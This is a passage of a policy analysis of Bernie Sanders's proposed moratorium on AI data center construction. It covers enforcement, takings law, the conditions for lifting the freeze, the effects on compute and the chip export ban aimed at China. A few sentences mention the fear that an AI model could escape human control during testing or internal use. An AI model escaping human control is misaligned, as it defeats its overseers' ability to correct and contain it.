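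The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, another Senate bill, would let two federal agencies collect data on data centers' annual electricity use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Moratorium Act's list of data to collect is much longer. The department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites, both to gather data for the reports and to check whether companies were obeying the freeze. It would first have to determine which sites met the definition and, for small ones, decide what "at scale" means.

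### No penalty for breaking the freeze

The bill sets no fine or prison term for a company that keeps building. It does not name an agency to order work to stop, and it does not give neighbors or environmental groups a right to sue. Energy Department inspectors could record ongoing construction, but the bill gives them no power to stop it.

The closest thing to a penalty is the secretary's power to make "future permitting" depend on compliance, but it is unclear which permits this covers. Local governments issue most of the approvals a data center needs. The federal permits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* are for the energy infrastructure that serves data centers, so a company whose project needed none of them would risk little by not complying.

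Congress could not require city and county building inspectors to enforce a construction freeze, even though they are the obvious people to do it because they already visit sites and can order work to stop. The Constitution does not allow Congress to command state and local officials to carry out a federal program. Each city could decide whether to help, and one that wanted a data center, such as Harwood, North Dakota, could decline.

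That leaves the Justice Department, which could ask a federal judge to order a company to stop. A company that defied the order would risk being held in contempt of court. But the department answers to the president, so if Congress passed the bill over Trump's veto, his administration could choose not to sue.

The freeze would deter some construction even without a penalty. Large public companies rarely break a federal law openly, and lenders, insurers and contractors would be reluctant to take part in an illegal project. The greater risk is that a company with a borderline site could call it something other than an AI data center, and nobody would have a clear duty to challenge that claim.

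### Congress's power to stop construction

States and cities have traditionally regulated land use, so opponents would probably argue that Congress has no power to stop a building project. The sponsors would rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. A Congressional Research Service report published on 3 September 2026 concluded that Congress could use this power to regulate the design, siting and construction of data centers, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel and an instrument of interstate commerce, and data centers are an essential part of the internet.

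No court has directly ruled on the point. Analysts in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) also described the extent of federal authority as untested, although the legal dispute in that article was mainly about whether Washington or the states should control electricity rates.

The sponsors have the stronger argument here. Building a data center is a commercial activity, and the finished site typically serves customers in many states. The bill also applies to companies, not state governments, so it avoids the rule against commanding state officials. It has no clause on whether stricter state and local laws would remain in force, although the AI Now Institute recommends one for any moratorium that includes federal regulations. Those laws probably would remain in force, because a company can obey both a federal freeze and a local ban.

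### Compensation for owners of stopped projects

Even if Congress can stop construction, it may have to pay for doing so. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. An owner who won such a claim would normally receive money from the federal government, but the freeze would stay in force.

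The leading case on temporary building halts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped most development around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to protect the water, and several hundred property owners sued. They argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking.

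The court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land regains its value when the ban ends. Judges must instead apply the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 decision, to each case, weighing how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

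The length of a halt is one factor among several in deciding whether it is a taking, and the court set no maximum. The majority counted the Lake Tahoe moratorium as 32 months and did not find that too long, though it accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. The dissenters counted six years and would have required compensation, according to CP&DR, a California planning publication. In his dissent, reprinted as *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III* (Rehnquist, 2002), Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that ordinary delays in land-use decisions are not takings.

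Two later Supreme Court decisions make only a modest difference. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the court held that temporary flooding caused by a federal dam could be a taking, confirming that the government can't avoid paying just because the harm ends. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) made it easier for owners to win when the government lets outsiders onto their land, but a construction freeze doesn't let anyone onto the land.

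The Moratorium Act is harder to defend than the Lake Tahoe halt in one respect, because it might never end. The Tahoe halt was to end when the agency there finished the plan it was preparing, while the federal freeze would end only when Congress passed a set of demanding laws. The longer the freeze lasted, the harder it would be to argue convincingly that the land would soon regain its value.

The federal freeze is easier to defend in another respect. The Tahoe owners could build almost nothing, whereas the owner of a frozen data center site could put up a warehouse, sell the land, or build a smaller data center that met neither of the bill's tests for coverage. An owner with an empty field would have a weak claim. The strongest claims would belong to companies like Prologis that already have permits and have put tens of millions of dollars into a structure that may be of little use for anything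 else.

Developers' lawsuits against local moratoriums offer limited guidance, because many rely on rules that don't bind Congress. *Machines Fight Back* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes a developer's $100 million suit against Hill County, Texas, as a takings-based claim. But the developer also argued that Texas counties generally have no zoning power, and the county repealed its moratorium before a court ruled. The developer then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. In North Carolina, a company that says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site is suing Chatham County under a state law on vested rights.

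Courts have also ruled against developers at an early stage. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in October that the village of Lordstown could refuse to review a plan filed days before its moratorium, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to Nashville's moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it claimed, though it may file again.

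According to Columbia Law School, a local government can reduce the risk of a successful compensation claim by keeping the halt short, applying it only to future projects, exempting applications already filed, and allowing exceptions for owners who would otherwise lose all beneficial use of their property. The Moratorium Act does none of these. Congress could add a hardship exception without weakening the freeze much. Exempting projects under way would remove the strongest claims for compensation, but it would also let companies finish the data centers closest to opening, which Sanders would most need to stop to slow AI soon.

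## The conditions for lifting the moratorium

To end the freeze in the way the Moratorium Act prescribes, Congress would have to enact "1 or more laws" that "ensure" a list of results, and one of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. The list in the U.S. Senate text has three parts:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Workers must benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, including through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
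- AI data centers built or upgraded after the freeze must not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They must also have local consent and create union jobs.

Congress could pass a law on AI products one year and a law on electricity the next, but the whole moratorium would continue until every required law was in place. The bill has no exemption for companies that already follow all the rules for data centers, so a developer with a clean, unsubsidized, union-built project would also have to wait.

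The moratorium would end once Congress enacted these laws, even if agencies had not yet carried them out. Construction could resume the day after the president signed the last one, perhaps years before a new approval agency had reviewed its first product.

The word "ensure" is a problem throughout the list because a law can order people to do things and punish them if they don't, but it can't guarantee a result such as workers benefiting from AI. The list could be read as requiring laws that aim at these results or laws that achieve them, and the bill doesn't name anyone to decide which reading applies. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the list as a minimum, since the laws are "not limited to" these items, but that phrase is not in the bill.

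### Approval of AI products before release

To meet the first condition, Congress would have to choose an agency, define an "artificial intelligence product", and ban companies from releasing one without approval. Read literally, the phrase covers email spam filters as well as the most powerful models. Congress would probably want to limit the approval requirement to powerful models or risky uses, but it is unclear whether that would meet the condition.

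Products would have to be "safe and effective", the same standard new drugs must meet in the United States. A drug company tests its product against a particular illness, but a general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and provide companionship to lonely teenagers, so reviewers would first have to decide what it should be effective at.

Anyone could read the law to check whether Congress had created an approval system. It would be much harder to tell whether the system worked, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't easily prove that a model has none. The condition also applies only to products that companies release, so a model would not need approval while its developer was testing it or using it internally. This is a large gap because Sanders fears that a model could escape human control, which could happen at either stage.

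The federal government already has a weaker system. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to some AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out or assist with cyberattacks.

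| | The bill's first condition | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Coverage | AI products in general | Models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| Purpose of review | Safety, effectiveness, health, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity | Cybersecurity |
| Timing | Before release | Up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" |
| Power to block a release | Yes, by refusing approval | None; the order disclaims any licensing requirement |

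The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, recounts these events. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion by late June.

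Their description is fair for the few companies involved, but this informal system would not meet the bill's condition, which requires an enacted law. Its legal basis is also weak. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the administration would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress to make approval mandatory. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, export-control rules are a strained fit for restricting AI models. Listing the models as controlled items might have given the government a firmer basis, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

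The public can't judge how strict the White House's AI framework is. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document that appears to be the framework itself.

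This secrecy supports a general objection to government approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block an AI company's revenue could extract concessions from it, including limits on speech. The Center for American Progress fears similar abuse, such as a president holding back one company's model and clearing a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor.

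The bill's condition would not prevent this, because Congress could meet it with a law that let the president approve or reject models in secret, with no deadline and no appeal. The Center for American Progress wants any such law to include mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a decision. Those would be sensible additions to the bill's list, since they would make approval harder to abuse without making it less strict.

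### Job losses and shared wealth

The second condition, which is the hardest to define, is that Congress put policies in place "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence". Congress might tax companies that replace workers with AI, pay companies to move staff into other roles, or restrict layoffs. Retraining and unemployment benefits mostly help people who have already lost their jobs, so on a strict reading they wouldn't count as prevention.

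Congress would also have to ensure that the public shares in the wealth AI companies generate. It could send households the proceeds of a new tax, or give the public a stake in the companies. Sanders is interested in the second approach, since Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that public ownership of AI is among his concerns.

Nobody could be confident that Congress had met this condition. A company that cuts 1,000 jobs may blame AI when the real cause is weak sales, or the reverse. The bill doesn't set an acceptable number of job losses or the amount of wealth the companies must share. A lenient Congress could fund a small job-protection program, point to the taxes AI companies already pay, and declare the condition met. On the strictest reading, the freeze would last until nobody lost a job to AI, which no law could achieve.

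Existing policy falls far short of any serious version of this. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it doesn't stop them from going ahead. In March the White House sent Congress a blueprint for AI legislation. The principles listed in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026) include protecting children, holding down electricity costs and teaching Americans to use AI, but not preventing job losses or sharing wealth.

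### The five rules for later data centers

The third condition applies only to AI data centers built or upgraded after the freeze ends. Existing sites could keep raising bills or receiving tax breaks until their owners upgraded them.

Of the conditions, current policy comes closest to meeting the one on consumers' bills. Congress could require data centers to pay for the power lines and plants they need, or go further and require them to have their own power source, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GRID Act would. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House in March that they would build or buy new generation and pay for infrastructure upgrades, Daly reports. Sanders replied that voters needed more than voluntary assurances. A regulator can check who paid for a new substation, but can only estimate what everyone's bills would have been without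 the data center.

The environmental rule sets no threshold for harm. A data center must not "exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment", but almost any large building does some harm, if only through the concrete in its foundations. Pollution permits usually cap emissions rather than ban them. For developers to be able to comply, Congress would need to set similar limits, such as a maximum for water use and a requirement to add enough carbon-free power to cover the site's demand. The administration, by contrast, issued an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centers.

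The local consent condition is difficult to apply because it is unclear who counts as local. The bill refers to communities that a data center would affect. That could mean only the host town, or it could include a town downwind and every customer of the same electric utility. Many towns can already reject a project through zoning, but their neighbors usually have no vote. If Congress defined the community and the form of the vote, compliance would be easy to check. However, a broad definition could let one town block a project that the host town wanted.

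The ban on subsidies would disrupt the sales tax exemptions that many states give data center equipment. Officials could find most direct grants and special tax breaks in public records. They would have more trouble deciding whether an electricity discount or a tax deduction that every business can claim counts as a subsidy, because the bill does not define the term.

The last rule requires union jobs with prevailing wages (the usual local rate for a trade), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements. A project labor agreement is a contract that a developer and construction unions sign before work begins, setting pay and conditions for the whole job. Inspectors could verify all of this from contracts and payrolls. The union requirement is harder to apply to permanent staff, because under federal labor law workers generally decide whether to join a union.

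Federal law already requires prevailing wages on many construction projects that receive federal money. But the fourth rule would bar data centers from taking that money, so Congress could not attach labor standards to a grant or tax credit. It would have to take the bigger step of imposing them directly on private projects.

### Repeal without meeting the conditions

None of these conditions would legally bind a later Congress, because one Congress cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary law. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium even if nothing had been done about AI, jobs or electricity.

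Congress could also pass a weak AI law, declare that it met the conditions, and end the freeze. If someone challenged this, a court would almost certainly follow the new law's express words rather than hold a trial on whether workers were sharing the gains from AI.

The moratorium continues until Congress expressly ends it, even if Congress has passed everything on the list. Without this requirement, a developer could start building and argue in court that several existing laws, taken together, already met the conditions.

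The force of the conditions is therefore political and depends on how many lawmakers are willing to hold out for them. Repeal would have to pass both chambers and either get the president's signature or survive a veto. Supporters of the moratorium could block it with a majority in the House, or usually with 41 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to end debate. They could then insist on the whole list or settle for half of it, so the list is best understood as an opening demand.

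### The freeze as leverage

Sanders mainly defends the moratorium as a way to gain time, so that democracy can "catch up" with AI. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* describes the aim as more research and public input. But the bill doesn't create a commission, fund AI research, schedule any votes or set a deadline for lawmakers to act. Its only research provision is the Energy Department's reports, which would describe data centers and reveal little about whether an AI model was safe.

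The bill's structure supports a stronger argument, based on bargaining. If Congress does nothing about AI now, companies can keep building data centers, so those that dislike a proposed regulation only have to help block it. Under the moratorium, congressional inaction would cost them money every month. A company that had fought federal approval of its products might accept it, or even lobby for it, in return for permission to build.

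One weakness of this argument is that companies could lobby for repeal instead, which would cost them less than accepting regulation and need no more votes. The bargain works only if they believe repeal will fail. Trump would probably sign a repeal at once, so until January 2029 the moratorium's supporters would have to block it in Congress.

Second, companies would want to know that meeting the conditions would be enough. In his speech to the Senate in early December, Sanders called for laws that pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Neither measure is among the bill's exit conditions, although its findings quote a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Companies could reasonably fear that if they agreed to every condition, they would face new ones. Sanders could fix this mismatch in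 January, when he plans to try again with a Senate majority behind him (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

The pressure would also be uneven, because a company with plenty of computing capacity might not mind a rule that stopped smaller competitors from catching up. No developer could earn an exemption by improving its own projects, so each would have little reason to improve them while it waited for Congress.

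### The risk of an open-ended ban

The main argument against the conditions is that Congress might never meet them. It rarely passes laws on AI. One of the exceptions, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. The law was narrow and had wide support in both parties. The Moratorium Act's conditions would require a licensing system, a jobs policy, a way of sharing wealth and five sets of rules for an industry, and many lawmakers would object to at least one of them.

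A Congress that passed the freeze might not be able to pass the laws required to lift it, because lawmakers can support a halt for different reasons. Frank Pallone might vote for one because of diesel generators and Hawley because of electricity rates, and neither would have to support a tax on AI companies. To lift the freeze in the prescribed way, they would have to agree on what should replace it.

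Some lawmakers might also prefer the freeze to any replacement. A member whose voters don't want data centers would have no reason to help meet the conditions, and the freeze would stay in place whenever negotiations failed. It could easily become permanent without anyone in Congress voting for a permanent ban.

Supporters can plausibly answer that voters would force Congress to act if the freeze was doing serious damage. But that pressure would favor repeal, because it is quicker than writing a licensing law.

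### The AI Now Institute's time-bound version

The AI Now Institute proposes a "time-bound" national moratorium that would stop approvals as well as construction. During the moratorium, local governments, states and utility commissions would write rules to protect their residents from data center developers. Unlike Sanders's plan, it would not require Congress to settle how to regulate AI or share its profits before building could resume.

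The proposal doesn't say how long the halt should last. Its title calls for a moratorium "Until Public Protections Are in Place". The institute lists the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which has no time limit, as a "strong example" of its approach. Of the institute's examples, only the proposed three-year halt on tribal lands has a fixed length.

A real end date would make the halt easier to defend in court against owners' claims for compensation, and easier for a cautious lawmaker to support. One deadlocked legislature would also matter less, because Ohio could write good rules even if Congress and Texas wrote none. But a developer that expected the halt to end in two years could wait, and would have little reason to accept permanent regulation. The states that moved slowest would have no protections when construction resumed. State rules also couldn't replace the federal approval of AI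 products that Sanders wants.

The institute's recommended clause protecting stricter state and local rules would matter in any deal to lift Sanders's freeze. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and the bill's conditions protect only a community's right to approve or reject a data center. Congress could therefore meet all the bill's conditions and override state AI laws in the same act.

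A compromise would end the freeze after a fixed period, such as two years, or as soon as Congress met the conditions, whichever came first. Companies would still have some reason to bargain, because two years is a long time in AI. Sanders could no longer hold out indefinitely, but lawmakers could more honestly call his proposal a pause.

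## Effects on AI development in the United States and abroad

The U.S. Senate text of the Moratorium Act opens with warnings from people who build AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, gives AI a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that society is mature enough to use it. Elon Musk compares AI to "summoning the demon".

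These warnings support the bill only if stopping construction would slow development of the AI they describe. It probably would, but by less than the length of the freeze, and the most advanced developers could protect themselves in ways that smaller companies could not.

### How power limits AI

A developer's capacity to train and run AI models, called compute, depends on how much power its sites can draw, how many chips each megawatt can power, and how fast each chip is. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

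The same amount of power can support very different amounts of compute. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW for its computing hardware, or nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has about 790 per megawatt. The Chinese company Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 per megawatt, so Colossus 2 has roughly two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as the Huawei site.

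A model's abilities also depend on its developers' methods and data. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that reviews AI each year, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. This model is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. Developers could keep making such improvements during a freeze.

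The freeze would mainly limit the electricity available to data centers. Companies could not open new sites, but chip designers would continue to improve their chips and researchers their methods. The bill does not define "upgrading," so it is unclear whether companies could install the better chips in existing buildings.

### A one-year freeze and a three-year freeze

A rough estimate of how much compute a freeze would remove starts with current US AI capacity. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. New York's peak is around 30 GW. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so 20 GW is a reasonable starting figure for US capacity.

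Growth is harder to estimate. Ostrovsky says that data centers' power needs have been doubling every year, but also that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030. Four years of doubling from 20 GW would bring demand to 320 GW. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts only 118 GW for all US data centers in 2030, including those that don't run AI. The 100 GW figure is more believable, and it implies growth of about 50% a year.

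Chips also improve. Worldwide compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If power doubled over the same period, compute per megawatt grew by a factor of about 1.3. The table applies both growth rates and sets today's US compute at 100.

| | Today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power without a freeze | 20 GW | 30 GW | 68 GW |
| Power with a freeze | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
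| Compute without a freeze | 100 | 195 | 740 |
| Compute with a freeze, if companies can install newer chips | 100 | 130 | 220 |
| Compute with a freeze, if they can't | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A one-year freeze would prevent 10 GW of data center growth, and a three-year freeze would prevent 48 GW. If companies could install newer chips during the freeze, US compute would be a third lower after one year than it would have been without the freeze, and 70% lower after three. If they couldn't, it would be about 50% lower after one year and 86% lower after three.

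Those are big reductions, but the delay is shorter than the freeze. With upgrades to newer chips, the United States would reach 220 after three years. Without a freeze, it would have passed that level after about 14 months, so a three-year freeze would set US compute back about 22 months. A one-year freeze would delay it by about seven months. A strict ban on upgrades would make the delay as long as the freeze itself, so the ban matters a great deal to anyone who wants the freeze to slow AI.

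The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If power doubled every year, a one-year freeze would remove half of the expected capacity and a three-year freeze would remove seven-eighths. The example also assumes that companies replace old chips at a steady pace. They might replace them faster during a freeze, since they would have nowhere else to put new ones.

Enough construction is under way to make the example realistic. The property company JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, and customers had already committed to 95% of it (Steele 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). Installed capacity was 39 GW at the end of 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale*. Both figures include ordinary data centers.

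The effect of a moratorium depends on how many planned data centers would otherwise be built, and analysts disagree about that number. According to one widely repeated estimate, only 5 GW of the 12 GW of capacity due to open in the US in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They agreed that many announced projects are speculative, and BloombergNEF found that companies with no previous data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects.

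Even serious data center projects can be delayed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico will be complete in 2028, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power before 2029 because it depends on a gas pipeline that federal regulators are still reviewing.

The freeze would affect compute quickly because it would stop half-built projects. Most customers signing for space today are contracting for delivery in 2028, according to Steele, so a moratorium that only blocked new permits would have little effect on compute before then.

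### What would continue in existing sites

Existing data centers could run at full power throughout a freeze. Their owners could still train new models, serve users and install better software. They would have to choose among those uses more carefully, which would probably benefit the companies whose work comes closest to the dangers described in the bill's findings.

Leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The rest supports other companies' products and research. In a shortage, cloud companies would rent to whoever paid most, and a leading developer with billions of dollars could outbid a university or a startup. Doubling its share of existing compute would give that developer about as much additional compute as a year of normal growth.

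Developers could also shift compute between their own projects. Ostrovsky presents estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in which the final training of released models takes less than a quarter of research compute. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A company could cut back on experiments to train one very large model, but developers find better methods by running experiments, so a long freeze would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

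Ostrovsky expects the largest training runs to need 10 GW by the end of the decade, about eight times the hardware power of Colossus 2. The freeze would not set a firm limit on the size of a run, because companies could link several existing sites with fiber-optic cable and train one model across them. This is technically harder than training at one site, and every site used for training would be unavailable to customers.

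Newer chips would help most with AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for basic computing power, because running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. If operators could refit old buildings with newer chips, the number of agents at work could keep rising quickly during a freeze, even though the bill responds to concerns about automation.

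A freeze would block much more of OpenAI's planned growth than SpaceXAI's, for reasons unrelated to how careful each company is. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about four-fifths of its planned power. OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.6 GW running in April out of more than 9 GW projected by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### The ban on chip exports

A moratorium that applied only in the United States would give companies a strong reason to build data centers abroad. Section 4 of the bill is meant to prevent this by cutting off other countries' supply of American chips.

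The proposal would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware", which means chips and any product that contains them, including computers, networking equipment and storage. The ban would apply only to hardware for use in an AI data center or "in the training or deployment of artificial intelligence models at scale". A company could still export a laptop to an accountant in Toronto, but not a rack of AI chips to a cloud company there.

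The ban also covers reexports, such as a shipment of American chips from Malaysia to China, and transfers within a foreign country, such as a sale from one Malaysian data center company to another.

A country is exempt from the ban only if it has laws in force "comparable to the laws described in" the freeze's exit conditions, which are the laws on AI approval, jobs, shared wealth and data centers that Congress would have to pass to end the freeze. A country with strict AI safety rules would still be covered if it gave data centers tax breaks or had no policy to prevent job losses from AI. Probably no country has the full set of laws. Read literally, the ban would therefore cover nearly the whole world from the first day, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

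The United States would also fail the test the bill sets for other countries. The ban applies "on and after" the date of enactment, and the bill compares other countries' laws with the laws it describes, whether or not those exist yet. This wording would weaken any argument that the ban can't begin until Congress has passed them.

How long the export ban would last depends on the laws of each importing country. The clause that lets Congress end the construction freeze applies only to section 3, so American companies could resume construction at home while the export ban continued for any country that had not passed comparable laws. Reports have tended to be unclear about this. NOTUS, for example, wrote that the ban would continue until the protections were in place, which could suggest that it would end along with the freeze.

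The word "comparable" gives the Commerce Department a lot of discretion, because the bill sets no procedure for judging another country's laws and requires no published list. The secretary would work for Trump until January 2029, and one who disliked the ban could decide that a friendly government's short AI statute was comparable.

### Construction outside the United States

Companies would want to move data center projects abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that how quickly a data center can get power affects its returns more than electricity prices or tax incentives do. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW site in the US more than $500 million over its lifetime. BloombergNEF already lists using more chips abroad as a possible industry response to a shortage of American power.

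Finding room for these data centers abroad would be difficult even without an export ban. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW would equal about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. The 48 GW removed by a three-year freeze would exceed the UK's entire generating capacity. No single ally could host that much, although several countries could each take a share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's partners are building a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5 GW campus.

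If the ban worked, those sites would get no new American chips, which would close off the main option for relocating. This would hurt allies. An operator in Osaka couldn't buy new chips even for a finished building, while an operator in Ohio might still be able to replace old chips with new ones. American companies would face the same limit at their own overseas sites, because the ban applies to hardware sent "to or in" a country, whoever owns it.

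Data centers already abroad could keep running under the ban. They hold roughly 28% of the AI compute added since 2022, including about 10% in China. Section 4 also covers hardware but not the rental of computing time, so a Chinese company could still use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet.

Enforcing the export ban would depend heavily on Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. A chip that Nvidia designs in California may go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Japanese data center without entering the United States. Existing export rules can cover some foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. The bill uses existing legal definitions of "export" and "reexport" and doesn't expressly expand that coverage, so the Commerce Department would have to write rules covering shipments from Taiwan to every affected country.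 Without those rules, the ban would miss much of the trade it is meant to stop.

### The argument about China

Critics of the bill mostly argue that it would help China. Senator John Fetterman wrote that "the emerging chassis of AI must be built by America" and called a moratorium "China First", Fox News reported. He also agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag", according to Daly. For much the same reason, influential White House advisers want the industry to build without limits, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

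Fetterman is right that the American moratorium would not force China to stop building, and Chinese developers could continue to train models on the chips they already have. But China's main shortage is of advanced chips, and the bill would restrict its access to them more tightly than the Trump administration does.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to allow, case by case, sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. That rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Section 4 would end these sales for AI use. It would also make smuggling harder, since smugglers often divert chips sold legally to third countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is roughly a third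 of China's total compute.

China can't easily make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need very fast memory to keep them supplied with data, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China produced, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is also harder to use and has more bugs, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

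These percentages compare Huawei with a growing Nvidia. A freeze would leave Nvidia far fewer places to sell its chips, so comparing each country's total compute is more useful. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, China had about two million at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, and a 72% share gives the United States about 12 million.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s would exceed all the AI computing power that Chinese factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does about the same number of calculations, so without new American chips, China would probably have around five million H100-equivalents by 2028 or 2029. The United States had 12 million, more than twice as many, at the end of 2025, before a year of very rapid growth.

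A freeze of one to three years would shrink the American lead in compute but probably wouldn't end it, as long as the export ban worked. If Congress kept the freeze but dropped the export ban, Fetterman would have a much stronger case, because buyers abroad could get the chips that American companies couldn't install at home. Current policy already lets some of those chips go to China.

The critics' argument also gets stronger with time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have access to 73 times as much fast memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei plans a new chip design for 2030 that would partly make up for its older manufacturing methods. The bill has no end date, so if Congress couldn't agree on its conditions, the freeze could last into the 2030s, which could let China catch up.

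A lead in compute also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in AI. OLMo's results show that a developer with good methods can match a much larger model on some tests, and Chinese developers could improve their methods while American ones were short of compute. China might also adopt AI faster in factories, research and the military. Critics' concerns about this are reasonable, and comparing the two countries' chip counts can't resolve them.

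Sanders rejects the idea that the United States should try to win an AI race. His position makes most sense if the main danger is that AI escapes everyone's control, because an American system that escaped control would be as bad as a Chinese one. It is less persuasive if the main danger is that a hostile government gets the most capable AI first. Many people worry about both, and for them the export ban is probably the most important part of the bill.

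### AI safety arguments for and against the freeze

Sanders said a moratorium would provide "time to understand the risks", NOTUS reported. Many AI safety researchers also want that time, but the proposals quoted in the bill would provide it by limiting AI development directly.

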